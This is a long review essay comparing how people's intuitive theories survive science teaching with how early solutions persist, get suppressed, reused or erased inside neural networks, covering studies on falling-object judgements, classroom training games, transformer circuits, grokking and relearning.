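College mechanics teachers got almost perfect scores on the questions set on the Moon. On the questions set on Earth, secondary and college teachers scored close to 33 percent, the score expected from guessing. University physics teachers did much better, but there were only nine of them. Education researchers have also made the mistake of ignoring air resistance. Potvin and colleagues found a 1983 test that asked which of two equally large balls, weighing 5 and 50 pounds, would reach the ground first when dropped from a roof. Its author marked "at the same time" as correct, but the heavier ball would land first.

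The idea that everything lands together also seemed to slow people down. People who had taken a physics course took over 300 milliseconds longer to give correct answers that contradicted it than correct answers that matched it, and the university teachers took over 500 milliseconds longer. However, part of this difference may come from the Moon trials, where "together" is always the right answer. Participants saw where each drop would take place three seconds before they saw the objects, so anyone who knew the rule could have been ready to answer before the objects appeared, while on Earth they had to compare the objects first.

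The errors do not depend on that timing. They could partly reflect haste, since some teachers might have worked out the right answers with a pencil and more time. The researchers also recruited different people for each group, and in different ways, so the study does not show anyone's beliefs changing. Even so, physics lessons seem the only plausible source of such a strong tendency to say "together".

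This result makes it less likely that ideas generally persist because they were learned first. Pupils in Québec study falling bodies at about 16, long after they have formed the idea that heavy things fall faster. Yet they apply the later idea to cases it does not fit, much as people do with a childhood theory. The later idea is also simpler than the correct account, which requires comparing mass with size. Simplicity and classroom repetition therefore seem to be enough to make an idea persist, although ideas learned first may still have an additional advantage.

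### Pictures and a seven-minute lesson

Shtulman and Young's two experiments, described earlier as tests of whether ambiguity or ignorance causes the delay, were also attempts to remove the conflict by teaching. Before running them, Shtulman and Young distinguished two ways the teaching might work. It might lead people straight to the scientific meaning, so that the intuitive answer never comes to mind, and people should then become both more accurate and faster. Or both answers might still come to mind, with people more likely to choose the scientific one, and accuracy should then rise while the delay remains.

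In the first experiment, with 100 undergraduates, the odds of a correct answer were about one and a half times as high for students who saw scientific images between statements as for those who saw everyday images or only a cross. They were no faster overall, and their gain in accuracy was not reliably larger for counterintuitive statements. The scientific images may therefore have made students generally more careful instead of helping them choose between two theories. Shtulman and Young doubt this, because being careful is of little use to someone who does not think of the relevant science, and because the everyday images did not make students less accurate. But students who saw the everyday images may have been as careful as usual. Shtulman and Young suggest mixing in blocks of statements without images to see whether the benefit continues.

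The second experiment gives better evidence because the benefit was specific to what the students had learned. Among the 138 undergraduates who took the seven-minute lesson, the accuracy gap between intuitive and counterintuitive statements fell from 10 points to 4 in the subject taught, but did not narrow similarly in the other subject.

The extra time students needed for counterintuitive statements fell slightly, but it had begun to fall before the lesson, as they got used to the task. The results were about 250 times more likely if the lesson had no special effect on this delay than if it had one. Young and Shtulman had found the same pattern in primary-school children, whose accuracy on counterintuitive statements in the subject taught rose from 65 to 75 percent, though they did not answer any faster.

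Shtulman and Young found the same result whether they averaged only correct answers or included wrong ones, which makes it less likely that the averages hid a gain in speed from the lesson. Averaging only correct answers could have hidden a gain because students got more of the hardest statements right after the lesson. Those additional answers were probably slow and could have cancelled out faster answers on the rest.

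Shtulman and Young conclude that teaching helps people resolve the conflict without removing it. They think learners add a scientific theory to the intuitive one and then have to learn which to use. Their results fit this view, but seven minutes is too short to show that the delay is permanent. People usually become accurate at a new skill, such as typing or driving, before they become fast.

A longer experiment could have people practise one subject for several weeks, then test them on new examples from it and on a subject they had not practised. If the delay shrank towards zero in the practised subject alone, the conflict would be a stage of learning. If it levelled off well above zero, the conflict would look more like a visual illusion. The biology professors had less trouble with plants than the students did, but still had some after about 25 years of teaching, which suggests something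 in between.

### Teaching children to stop and think

Another approach is to train children to hold back their first answer. A team at Birkbeck, University of London, and University College London developed a computer game called Stop and Think for pupils in Year 3 (aged seven and eight) and Year 5 (nine and ten). It looks like a television quiz. When a question appears, the screen locks for five seconds so that nobody can answer immediately. Three cartoon contestants explain their reasoning. One is right, another has the common misconception and the third is wrong in some other way. Classes play for about 12 minutes, three times a week for ten weeks.

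Wilkinson, Smid and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-Specific Inhibitory Control Training to Improve Children's Learning of Counterintuitive Concepts*, compared 172 children who played the game with 284 who had ordinary lessons. Year 3 children who played improved more on a test of counterintuitive questions, including questions on topics the game had not covered. After accounting for their earlier scores, playing the game explained about 6 percent of the remaining variation in their later scores. Year 5 children showed no reliable improvement. The children also did not get better at a general test of inhibition, in which they had to name an animal by its body when the picture showed another animal's head.

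The schools were not comparable, because the researchers could not fully randomise them. The Year 3 children who played the game came from schools where at most 7 percent of pupils were eligible for free school meals, a common sign of low family income. For the Year 3 comparison group, the average was 25 percent. Wilkinson and colleagues adjusted for children's scores before the training, but children in better-off schools may also have learned faster during those ten weeks.

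Two larger trials assigned the game at random. In each school, either Year 3 or Year 5 played it while the other year group did not. Roy, Rutt and colleagues (2019) evaluated the first in *Stop and Think*, and Takala, Kuo and colleagues (2025) the second in a report of the same title. The effects below are in standard deviations, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| | First trial | Second trial |
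|---|---|---|
| Schools | 89 | 173 |
| Pupils in the science analysis | 2,735 | 6,033 |
| Effect on science | 0.12 (0.02 to 0.22) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| Effect on mathematics | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.19) | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) |
| Year group with a clear gain in science | Year 5 | Year 3 |

An effect of 0.11 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The two trials found very similar small benefits for science, which is good evidence that the game has some effect. However, the trials differed in which year group benefited. In the first, only Year 5 clearly gained, while in the second the effect on science was 0.16 in Year 3 and only 0.02 in Year 5.

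The trials do not show that the game works by training children to hold back misconceptions. Roy and colleagues found no improvement in general inhibition. Takala and colleagues found no evidence that pupils gave fewer answers based on misconceptions, but their test was too unreliable to be conclusive. Only about a quarter of the teachers they surveyed thought the game had made pupils less impulsive. Many teachers and pupils found the mathematics questions too easy, and Takala and colleagues suggest that such questions gave children little to hold back.

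The gain in science could also have come from extra science teaching. Half of each session was science and half was mathematics, so a teacher who ran one at the start of a mathematics lesson replaced six minutes of mathematics with science. Over 29 sessions, this could add up to almost three hours. In the first trial, some of the comparison classes played a different computer game, and their pupils made less progress than those who played Stop and Think, so the novelty of a computer game is an unlikely explanation. But the other game taught social skills, so it gave those classes no extra science. A better comparison would be a version of Stop and Think with the same questions and contestants but no enforced pause.

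### Can the right answer become the first one?

People need training in holding back a wrong answer only if it keeps coming to mind first, and research on reasoning puzzles suggests that it doesn't have to. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think at first that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From Bias to Sound Intuiting*, explained the solution to people and then gave them similar problems. Participants had to give a first answer under time pressure while remembering something else, and could then think again. After the training, most were right the first time. For some, the improvement lasted at least two months.

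These people were no longer correcting a wrong first answer by thinking it over. If science teaching can do the same, people with long training should not have to depend on slow correction. Schoenmakers and De Neys's project applies the same two-answer method to counterintuitive scientific statements. Many physics teachers quickly said "together" about the falling objects even when it was wrong, which suggests that a taught answer had become their intuition.

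But the bat-and-ball puzzle differs from a theory about the world, because people rarely see anything in everyday life that makes 10 cents seem right, whereas they see the sun cross the sky every day. A correct first answer also does not show that the old one has gone. Both may come to mind, with the correct one now stronger, in which case people would answer correctly under pressure but take slightly longer than on a question with no conflict. To find out, researchers would have to measure the delay as well as the first answer, and retest people after a long period without practice.

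Some researchers think that teachers should not try to remove the old ideas. In *The coexistence claim and its possible implications for success in teaching*, Potvin (2017) recommends that they "stop the war on misconceptions". Shtulman and Young similarly suggest showing students where intuition still affects people's behaviour, so that they can recognise the conflict when it arises. The old ideas are also sometimes right. Children think that heavier things fall faster, and a teacher who simply tells them that mass makes no difference replaces one overgeneralised rule with another. The teacher could instead compare a beach ball full of air with one full of water to show when the childhood idea is right, then use objects falling on the Moon to show when it is wrong.

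## What becomes of early solutions inside a neural network?

Psychologists have to infer from an adult's hesitation that an old theory is still there, but researchers who study artificial networks can look for an early solution more directly. They can use a saved checkpoint to find the part of the network that produced it, then delete the same part from the finished network and see what changes. Such experiments have found at least four outcomes. Some early solutions remain and still affect the answers to unfamiliar inputs. Others are superseded by something the network learns later, become part of a later solution, or disappear.

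Most of the networks in these experiments are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer passes a sequence of symbols, such as words, through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, small units that each draw information from some symbols more than others and pass it on. A circuit is a group of parts that together carry out a task. To find out what a part does, researchers use ablation, which means deleting its output, or replacing it with an average, and running the network again.

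### A rule that appears only on unfamiliar strings

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. They chose the training strings so that two rules always gave the same label. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones as the string is read from left to right. Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither.

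Another, much cruder rule labels a string true if it starts with an opening bracket. Every properly nested string starts that way, so this first-symbol rule labels all the true strings correctly. It mislabels half of the false ones, so it scores only about 75 percent on the training data.

| String | Equal count | Proper nesting | First symbol | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(())" | True | True | True | Yes |
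| "(()(" | False | False | True | Yes |
| "())(" | True | False | True | No |
| ")(" | True | False | False | No |

The last two strings, "())(" and ")(", distinguish the rules. Both have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but neither is properly nested, because "())(" has two closing brackets and only one opening bracket in its first three symbols, and ")(" starts with a closing bracket. A network that counts brackets will label both strings true, one that checks nesting will label both false, and one that uses the first symbol will label only "())(" true.

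Li and colleagues tested each of the 270 trained networks on 1,000 strings of these unfamiliar kinds, and 18 answered according to the first symbol. All 270 had reached at least 99 percent accuracy on ordinary strings, which the first-symbol rule alone could not achieve, so these 18 must also contain a mechanism that detects unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. On ordinary strings, this mechanism corrects the first-symbol rule's errors. The unfamiliar strings all have equal numbers, so the mechanism detects nothing and the first symbol determines the answer. Further tests on ordinary strings would not reveal that these networks rely on the first-symbol rule.

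All 18 networks that followed the first-symbol rule on unfamiliar strings were among the 30 one-layer networks that Li and colleagues trained without weight decay. Weight decay, a common addition to training, slightly shrinks all of a network's adjustable numbers, or weights, at every step. A weight then stays large only if it keeps reducing the network's errors enough to make up for the shrinking. The 60 networks trained with weight decay all counted instead.

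Li and colleagues suggest that the 18 networks contain a vestigial circuit, one that was needed early in training and remains even though it no longer is. On this account, the networks first learned to use the opening symbol, then learned to count and to suppress the older circuit on ordinary strings. Without weight decay, nothing removed it. Shtulman and Lombrozo doubted that childhood theories survive as useless leftovers, partly because the brain prunes connections it does not use. In a network, the engineer decides whether to apply such pruning, and in this study the leftover rule appeared only in networks trained without it.

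Li and colleagues present the vestigial circuit as a hypothesis. In its favour, many one-layer networks that ended up counting had earlier gone through a stage when their scores on unfamiliar strings matched what the first-symbol rule would produce. However, the researchers could check individual answers only at five saved checkpoints. Deeper networks also passed through the same range of scores, but at the checkpoints they were not using the first symbol.

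Another explanation also fits the answers. The combined rule "equal numbers, and starts with an opening bracket" labels every training string correctly and gives the same answers as the first-symbol rule on the unfamiliar strings. A network could have learned this combined rule as a whole, without suppressing or retaining an earlier rule. Weight decay might then discourage the combined rule because checking the first symbol requires extra weight without improving accuracy. To distinguish the explanations, researchers would have to locate the part of the network that checks the first symbol and trace it back to the early checkpoints.

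Weight decay does not remove every part of a network that hurts its performance on unfamiliar inputs. In some of the deeper networks, Li and colleagues found attention heads that made the network worse at applying the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. These heads were more common with weight decay than without it, so the researchers reject the idea that they are remnants of an earlier solution. The heads may be side effects of learning to nest, or they may work properly only on ordinary strings.

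The same experiment shows that a test on ordinary data can easily miss such parts. When Li and colleagues removed the attention patterns by making all the heads spread their attention evenly, accuracy on ordinary strings fell by an average of only 0.6 percent, but accuracy on unfamiliar strings often changed a great deal.

### Copying a name before suppressing it

Larger language models also go through stages in which a simple habit produces wrong answers. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied unfinished sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the name that appears once, not "John", which appears twice. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released 154 checkpoints of each model.

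The Pythia model with 160 million weights began near 50 percent, the score expected from guessing between the two names. By step 2,000 of 143,000 it favoured the correct name in only 31.7 percent of sentences, and it later recovered to almost perfect accuracy. At the low point neither name was usually its most likely next word, but "John" was about twice as likely as "Mary". Meanwhile, the model steadily improved at predicting ordinary text. Nine more models of the same size, trained with different random starting points or data orders, had a similar dip.

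Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the error to 21 of the model's 144 attention heads. When they replaced these heads' output with an average from sentences without a repeated name, the model's preference shifted towards the correct name. They then changed the information the heads received from the first mention of the repeated name to match a different name. The heads favoured that different name, which shows that they were copying a particular name and not just reacting to repetition.

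In the finished model, another head lowers the score of the repeated name. It directs 93 percent of its attention at the end of the sentence to the second mention of that name. At the low point it directed less than 1 percent there, and 1,000 steps later 85 percent. To test whether the growth of this head could explain the recovery, Dahiya and Blondin copied its final weights into the model at the low point and left everything else unchanged:

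| Model size (weights) | Correct at low point | Correct after transplant | Share of the eventual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 32% | 69% | 35% |
| 410 million | 29% | 89% | 68% |
| 1 billion | 36% | 81% | 41% |

The last column shows how far the transplant moved the gap between the two names' scores towards its value in the finished model. Transplanting eight other heads, chosen at random, closed at most 11 percent of that distance. Making the immature head's output up to 16 times stronger did not help much either, so the head had yet to learn what to do, rather than simply being too weak.

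This looks like the inhibition that some psychologists propose in adults. If the finished models worked that way, removing the suppressing head should bring the old mistake back. But when Dahiya and Blondin replaced that head's output with an average, the three models still chose correctly in 78, 90 and 99 percent of sentences. Other heads may have kept suppressing the name, since a separate search of the smallest model found 14 that do so. The copying heads had also changed. They did much less harm in the finished models than at the low point, and in the released 160-million-weight model they had become useful.

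Suppression therefore seems to explain the models' recovery better than their final state. By the end of training, the early copying is no longer simply a wrong answer that another part of the model suppresses. The suppressing head depends partly on the first layer's information about repetition, which had contributed to the mistake at the low point. When the researchers removed that information from the finished 160-million-weight model, the head's attention to the repeated name fell from 93 to 68 percent. The same reversal appeared in two separately trained GPT-2 models, where replacing the first layer's output with its output for a sentence without repetition improved answers early in training but made them much worse at the end.

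### Shallow features that later learning needs

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) had found a clearer case of reuse in an earlier paper, *The Heuristic Core*. They further trained BERT, an early transformer language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A network can do fairly well at this by assuming that a sentence follows if it repeats the other's words. This shortcut fails on pairs such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". BERT's accuracy on ordinary pairs levelled off early in this training, while its accuracy on pairs where the shortcut fails rose much later.

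One explanation was that the network contained two separate circuits, a shallow one and a better one, and eventually came to rely on the better one. To test this, Bhaskar and colleagues searched for smaller versions of the finished network that gave nearly the same answers on ordinary pairs. They ran the search 12 times at each of several sizes. Versions with about half the parts removed did almost as well as the full network on ordinary pairs, but their results on trick pairs varied widely. Versions with about 70 percent removed failed almost all the trick pairs.

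The same nine attention heads appeared in every version, whether or not it handled trick pairs. If the two solutions were separate, the versions that handled these pairs should have used different heads from those that did not. The nine heads also appeared in versions extracted from the checkpoint just before the network began to improve on trick pairs. Bhaskar and colleagues call them the heuristic core. Four attend to words that the two sentences share, and most of the others attend to a neighbouring word or to the marker between the sentences.

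Removing heads from this core barely affected ordinary pairs, but could ruin the network's performance on pairs in which the second sentence swaps subject and object:

| Heads removed | Correct on ordinary pairs | Correct on swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% |
| The most important core head | 82.9% | 45.4% |
| Three core heads | 80.4% | 3.6% |

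Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that heads outside the core use its output to compute something more complicated. Detecting that both sentences contain "doctor" and "president" may be a necessary step towards detecting that the two words have changed places, even though the overlap alone does not show whether one sentence follows from the other. Deleting the core heads to remove the network's shortcut would therefore make the problem worse. DiSessa similarly expects students to build correct physics out of the intuitions that mislead them.

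In the last row, the network is right about only 3.6 percent of swapped pairs. It accepts the other 96 percent, as if shared words were enough. The network therefore still uses the shortcut without three heads that seemed to belong to it, so other parts of the network must also be able to produce the shortcut. Not all of the core helps with trick pairs, since removing one head in a high layer raised accuracy on another type of trick pair from 33 to 41 percent.

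BERT had also been trained on a great deal of text before this, and several of the same heads turned up when the researchers trained it on a different task. The shallow features may therefore come from that original training, if these heads could already detect repeated words. Bhaskar and colleagues found similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but warn that models with more than seven billion weights may behave differently.

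In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) found further signs of reuse by following 10,000 features in a network that classifies photographs. Simple features, such as patches of colour, dominated early in training, and complex ones, such as ears, emerged gradually. Over time, the features that mattered most to the network's answers became available in earlier layers, where later layers could build on them. However, Fel and colleagues measured where each feature could be read out, which does not establish that the complex features depend on the simple ones.

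Memorised answers can also reuse parts of a network that support correct reasoning. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examines networks that had learned to answer questions in several steps and had also memorised some wrong answers from faulty training data. When the researchers removed the intermediate results used for correct reasoning, the networks also became worse at reproducing the memorised wrong answers, even though memorisation does not in principle require those results. When two solutions share parts in this way, it is hard to delete one without damaging the other.

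### Erasing a memorised solution

The best evidence that an early solution can disappear comes from networks that do arithmetic. They sometimes answer every training example correctly early in training but fail on new ones until much later, a pattern called grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37. The training data contained 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

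A network can memorise the answer to each training pair, or it can learn a rule that works for every pair. The main network that Nanda and colleagues examined eventually learned to treat numbers as angles on a circle. For numbers *a* and *b*, its score for each possible answer *c* is roughly a weighted sum of five terms of the form

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When *c* is the right answer, every term reaches its maximum of 1. A single term would not distinguish the right answer reliably. With *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. With *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so the sum rules it out.

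Because Nanda and colleagues knew what the rule looked like, they could follow it and the memorised answers separately through training. They deleted the five terms from the scores to see how well the network did by memory, and deleted everything else to see how well it did by the rule. Training fell into three stages, measured in epochs, or passes through the training data:

| Stage | Epochs | What happened |
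|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | The network learned the training pairs without using the rule |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The rule grew and gradually took over on training pairs, but new pairs still came out wrong |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised solution faded and accuracy on new pairs jumped |

The network had thus formed the general rule well before it could answer new pairs correctly. The sudden improvement came only when the memorised solution stopped interfering.

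Weight decay explains why the memorised solution fades. With it, training reduces the sum

error on the training examples + (*α*/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

where *α* sets the strength of the decay. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, point out that memorising takes more weight for every extra example, whereas a general rule takes the same weight for a thousand examples as for ten thousand. With enough examples, the rule gives equally confident answers for less weight. Training can then reduce the sum by strengthening the rule and weakening the memorised solution, even after the network has got every training example right.

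In the addition experiment, weight decay shrank every weight by 0.1 percent each epoch. A weight subject only to this decay would halve in about 700 epochs and fall to 1 percent of its original size in about 4,600, which is also the length of the clean-up stage. The comparison is only rough, because some memorising weights would still have been reducing errors at first, so training would have worked against their decay.

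Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, proves a more general version of this account. Once a network has memorised its training data, further training in effect searches for the smallest weights that still fit the data perfectly. The proof covers the limiting case of extremely small training steps and weight decay. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same sequence of stages for other mathematical operations, though in one case the general circuit took until epoch 87,000 to form.

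### When is the clean-up complete?

In the addition network, almost nothing of the memorised solution survived. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the part of the signal that carried the rule, the network's average error rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 it would have had if it gave all 113 answers equal probability. A faint trace did remain, since deleting everything except the rule's terms from the scores reduced the error by 70 percent, but that error was already only 0.00000024.

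In theory, weight decay need not remove the memorised solution completely. Suppose that a network needs a total strength of 1 from its two solutions, and that the memorised one takes twice as much weight as the rule for the same strength. If the rule has strength *g* and the memorised solution has strength *m*, the penalty in the simplest case is proportional to *g*² + 4*m*². This sum is 1 if the network uses only the rule, but 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8 if the rule has strength 0.8 and the memorised solution has strength 0.2. Weight decay can therefore preserve a weak version of the old solution. In deeper networks, the penalty rises less steeply with strength, and keeping only the rule can give the lowest penalty. Varma and colleagues show that both results occur in their simplified model.

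Which solution is more efficient also depends on the amount of training data. With very few examples, memorising requires smaller weights than the rule, so at some critical number of examples the two are equally efficient. Near that number, Varma and colleagues found networks that improved late but only to middling accuracy, 83 percent in one case, as their theory predicted for a mixture of the two solutions. They also took networks that had learned the rule and trained them further on far fewer examples. These networks went back to memorising and again failed on new pairs, which shows that a clean-up can be reversed if the conditions that caused it change.

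A memorised solution also stays if the network still needs it. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, gave networks addition problems in which as many as 80 percent of the training answers were random and wrong. No rule predicts random answers, so a network can fit them only by memorising. The networks with the most errors in their data seemed not to have learned addition. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron, accuracy on new problems became almost perfect. The networks had learned the rule, and the memorised answers were masking it. Sorting whole neurons into two groups worked less well, because many neurons took part in both solutions.

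Late improvement on new examples does not by itself prove that a network has erased its early solution. Nanda and colleagues' networks never showed this improvement without weight decay or something similar, but *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that learned modular arithmetic late without it, while their weights kept growing. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reproduces the sudden late improvement in a network too simple to memorise its training data, so it had no memorised solution to lose. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes transformers that behaved as if they had grokked although the general circuit had not formed. To establish that an early solution is gone, researchers have to look inside the network.

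Even that is easier for the new solution than for the old one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of attempts to explain how networks work, reports that researchers usually derive their measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. These measures are good at showing when the final rule began to form, but they may overlook remnants of an early solution that works differently. A remnant like the first-symbol rule, which affects only unfamiliar inputs, would be especially easy to miss.

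More training and stronger weight decay help networks generalise only up to a point. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic with 384 combinations of settings and fitted a formula for when they began to generalise. Networks generalised about four times sooner when the amount of data was doubled, about 1.6 times sooner when weight decay was doubled, and only 1.2 times sooner when network width was doubled. But *To grok or not to grok* (2023) shows that extremely strong weight decay eventually removes the general solution too, leaving the network no more accurate than chance. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that some networks lost much of their accuracy on new examples when training continued long after they had generalised.

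### Which conditions favour which outcome?

An early solution is most likely to disappear when a later one can do everything it did with smaller weights, the training data contain enough examples for that difference to matter, and weight decay has time to act. The arithmetic networks met all three conditions. Once they had learned the rule, their memorised answers were no longer useful, and keeping them required large weights.

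If the later solution uses the early one, weight decay is unlikely to remove the early one, because losing it would increase the network's errors. This is the most likely outcome when the early solution detects something true and relevant, such as two sentences containing the same words, and is wrong only in what it infers from this. A memorised table of sums contains nothing similar that a general rule could use.

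Suppression probably arises when an early habit is right in many situations and wrong in a few. Copying a recent name is often a good way to predict the next word of a story, so removing the habit would do little to improve the network's predictions. A head that lowers the repeated name's score in sentences where copying would be wrong corrects those mistakes and leaves the habit available elsewhere. Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying develops first, but suppression may be useless until the network has learned to copy.

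An early solution can remain as a hidden influence when it causes no errors on the training data and nothing penalizes keeping it. The bracket networks were never trained on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so relying on the first symbol in such strings never counted as an error. Adding those strings to the training data would probably have corrected the answers even without weight decay, although the circuit might have survived in a suppressed form.

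The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Li and colleagues compared otherwise similar networks with and without weight decay, and Varma and colleagues varied the amount of data, but the conditions for reuse and suppression come from comparing experiments that also differ in task, size and training method. A single network can also move from one outcome to another, as when the copying heads in the released 160-million-weight Pythia model went from harmful to useful. None of these experiments changed which solution a network learned first, so they do not show that any early solution survived because it was early.

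## Does being learned first leave a lasting mark on a network?

The solutions that networks learn first, like children's first theories, are usually also the simpler ones. To separate the effect of being early from the effect of being simple, researchers can keep the material the same and reverse the order, teaching a network a difficult rule first and adding an easy one later. If only simplicity matters, the order should make no difference, but if being early also matters, the difficult rule should gain an advantage from coming first. Path dependence is the degree to which a trained network depends on the order and course of its training, and not only on its data and objective.

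### One easy feature and one hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) made this comparison in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. Their simplest networks received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to give two separate answers. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard answer was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining 27 inputs were noise. Because each answer had its own output, the networks could not use the easy feature as a shortcut to the hard one. By the end of training, they gave both answers perfectly on new examples.

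The researchers then measured how much of the activity in the last layer before the outputs depended on each feature. Let φ(*I*) be the list of activity values for an input *I*, with the average subtracted, and let *f*(*I*) be the value of the feature. The researchers found the linear formula *W* that best predicts the activity from the feature alone. The representation variance explained by the feature is the share of all the variation in activity that this prediction accounts for:

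*R*² = 1 − (average of ‖φ(*I*) − *W f*(*I*)‖²) / (average of ‖φ(*I*)‖²)

Suppose a layer has only two units. One switches between −3 and 3 with the easy feature, and the other between −1 and 1 with the hard feature. The easy feature then explains 9/(9 + 1), or 90 percent, of the variance, and the hard feature explains 10 percent. Both can still be read from the activity without error, so a small share of the variance doesn't mean that the layer represents a feature poorly.

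In the trained networks, the easy feature had by far the larger share. The networks mastered it almost at once, but its share kept growing long afterwards, especially while they were improving on the hard feature.

Teaching the easy feature first changed little, because the networks learn it first anyway. When the researchers waited until the networks had mastered the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap between the two narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

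Part of the remaining gap could come from the measure, because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. With two inputs, for example, it can test whether at least one is on but not both, or test separately for each of the two cases in which exactly one is on. These methods leave different intermediate results in the network's activity, and a measure based only on the final answer misses them. Lampinen and colleagues therefore gave each of the 16 possible patterns of the four hard inputs its own label and measured how much variance the labels together explained. The gap stayed large in networks that had learned both features at once, but it vanished in networks that had learned the hard feature first, and in some of those cases the hard inputs came out slightly ahead. The easy feature thus seems to dominate only when the hard feature comes later and can be represented in more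 ways.

Although this experiment taught the hard feature first, the information behind the easy feature was in the network from the start. The easy feature depends on a single input, and random weights pass that input along well enough for a linear readout to recover it from an untrained network with at least 98 percent accuracy.

A larger share can affect later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activity of finished networks, using labels that the two features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. But the size of a feature's share is not a reliable sign of when it was learned. A ResNet, a type of image network, learned colour before shape, yet represented shape more strongly when each picture contained a single object. In some of the simple networks, dropout, a common training method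 that randomly switches off units, gave the hard feature a slightly larger share. Both features were also correct and in use throughout, so the experiment shows that learning order affects how a network represents features, but it does not show that a discarded idea survives.

### The same text at different times

Two studies of language models also varied when the models saw otherwise similar material. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 135 million weights on general web text, then on text about music, then on text about chemistry. They kept the total amount of music text fixed, but moved a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of it into the first stage, mixed with the web text. The more they moved, the worse the models predicted music text just after the music stage, and the better they predicted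 it after the chemistry stage. The researchers conclude that it is best to split the music text between the first two stages.

Feng and colleagues explain the result with a simplified two-layer network. General text strengthens only the features it uses, and a feature with zero strength at the start of the music stage stays at zero. The network then has to learn about music by changing features it shares with other subjects, and training on chemistry overwrites them. If training includes some music text early, the network can form separate features for music, which chemistry text does not change. This gives early learning an advantage, but the early music text was also scattered among web pages, while the late music text came in a block. To show how much of the benefit comes from timing, they would need to scatter the same text near the beginning and near the end of the first stage.

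Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, found a trace of training order that serves no apparent purpose. They taught a language model with about a billion weights facts about famous people under invented names, in six successive batches. A linear classifier could tell from the model's activity whether a name came from the first batch or the last with over 90 percent accuracy, even for names it had not been trained on. They then trained the model for 30 passes through all six batches shuffled together. A classifier retrained on the new activity was still right about 63 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. They suggest that training gives a network no reason to remove a distinction that does no harm.

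However, this trace mostly reflects how recently the model was trained on the names. When the researchers retrained the model on an earlier batch, that batch moved to the "most recent" end of the scale, and having come first gave it no special position.

### Relearning a forgotten language

A network that fails every question about something it once knew may still retain part of it. To check, researchers can teach it the same thing again. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, found in the 1880s that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, and psychologists call the difference savings:

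savings = (steps a newcomer needs − steps the relearner needs) / steps a newcomer needs

Choosing a newcomer to compare against is the difficult part. A network that has learned any language may pick up another quickly because it can already process speech, so comparing it with an untrained network would make the savings look too large. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) points out that studies have used quite different comparisons, including the learner's own earlier progress and learners who never met the material. The best comparison is with a network that was trained for just as long on something else.

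*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) included such a comparison. They trained speech-recognition networks on German recordings for 8,400 updates, then switched abruptly to French. The set-up imitates international adoption, in which a child stops hearing one language and grows up with another. As adults, adoptees usually speak the new language like natives and have no conscious memory of the old one. Yet Korean-born adoptees in Sweden and the Netherlands relearned Korean sound distinctions unusually fast, although those in Sweden did worse than other Swedish speakers at judging Korean grammar.

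The networks lost German quickly. Within 4,000 updates, their accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word had fallen to 25.9 percent, about the same as when they received scrambled sound. Their accuracy in French eventually reached 93.6 percent, compared with 93.7 percent for networks that had learned only French. When retrained on German, they reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than the French-only networks and 12.8 percent fewer than networks that had learned English before French. Early practice with a language other than German therefore explains little of the advantage.

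The fall to 25.9 percent probably overstates the loss. The researchers tested German after the switch by connecting the network's sound-processing part, which was still changing, to an output part from a network trained only on German. A mismatch between the two may have caused some of the failure. The first four of the 12 sound-processing layers kept the clearest traces of German, and swapping them with those of a French-only network reduced the relearning advantage more than swapping later layers did. Plantinga and colleagues think low-level features last because everything above them depends on them. The early features that sentence-comparing networks reuse may last for the same reason.

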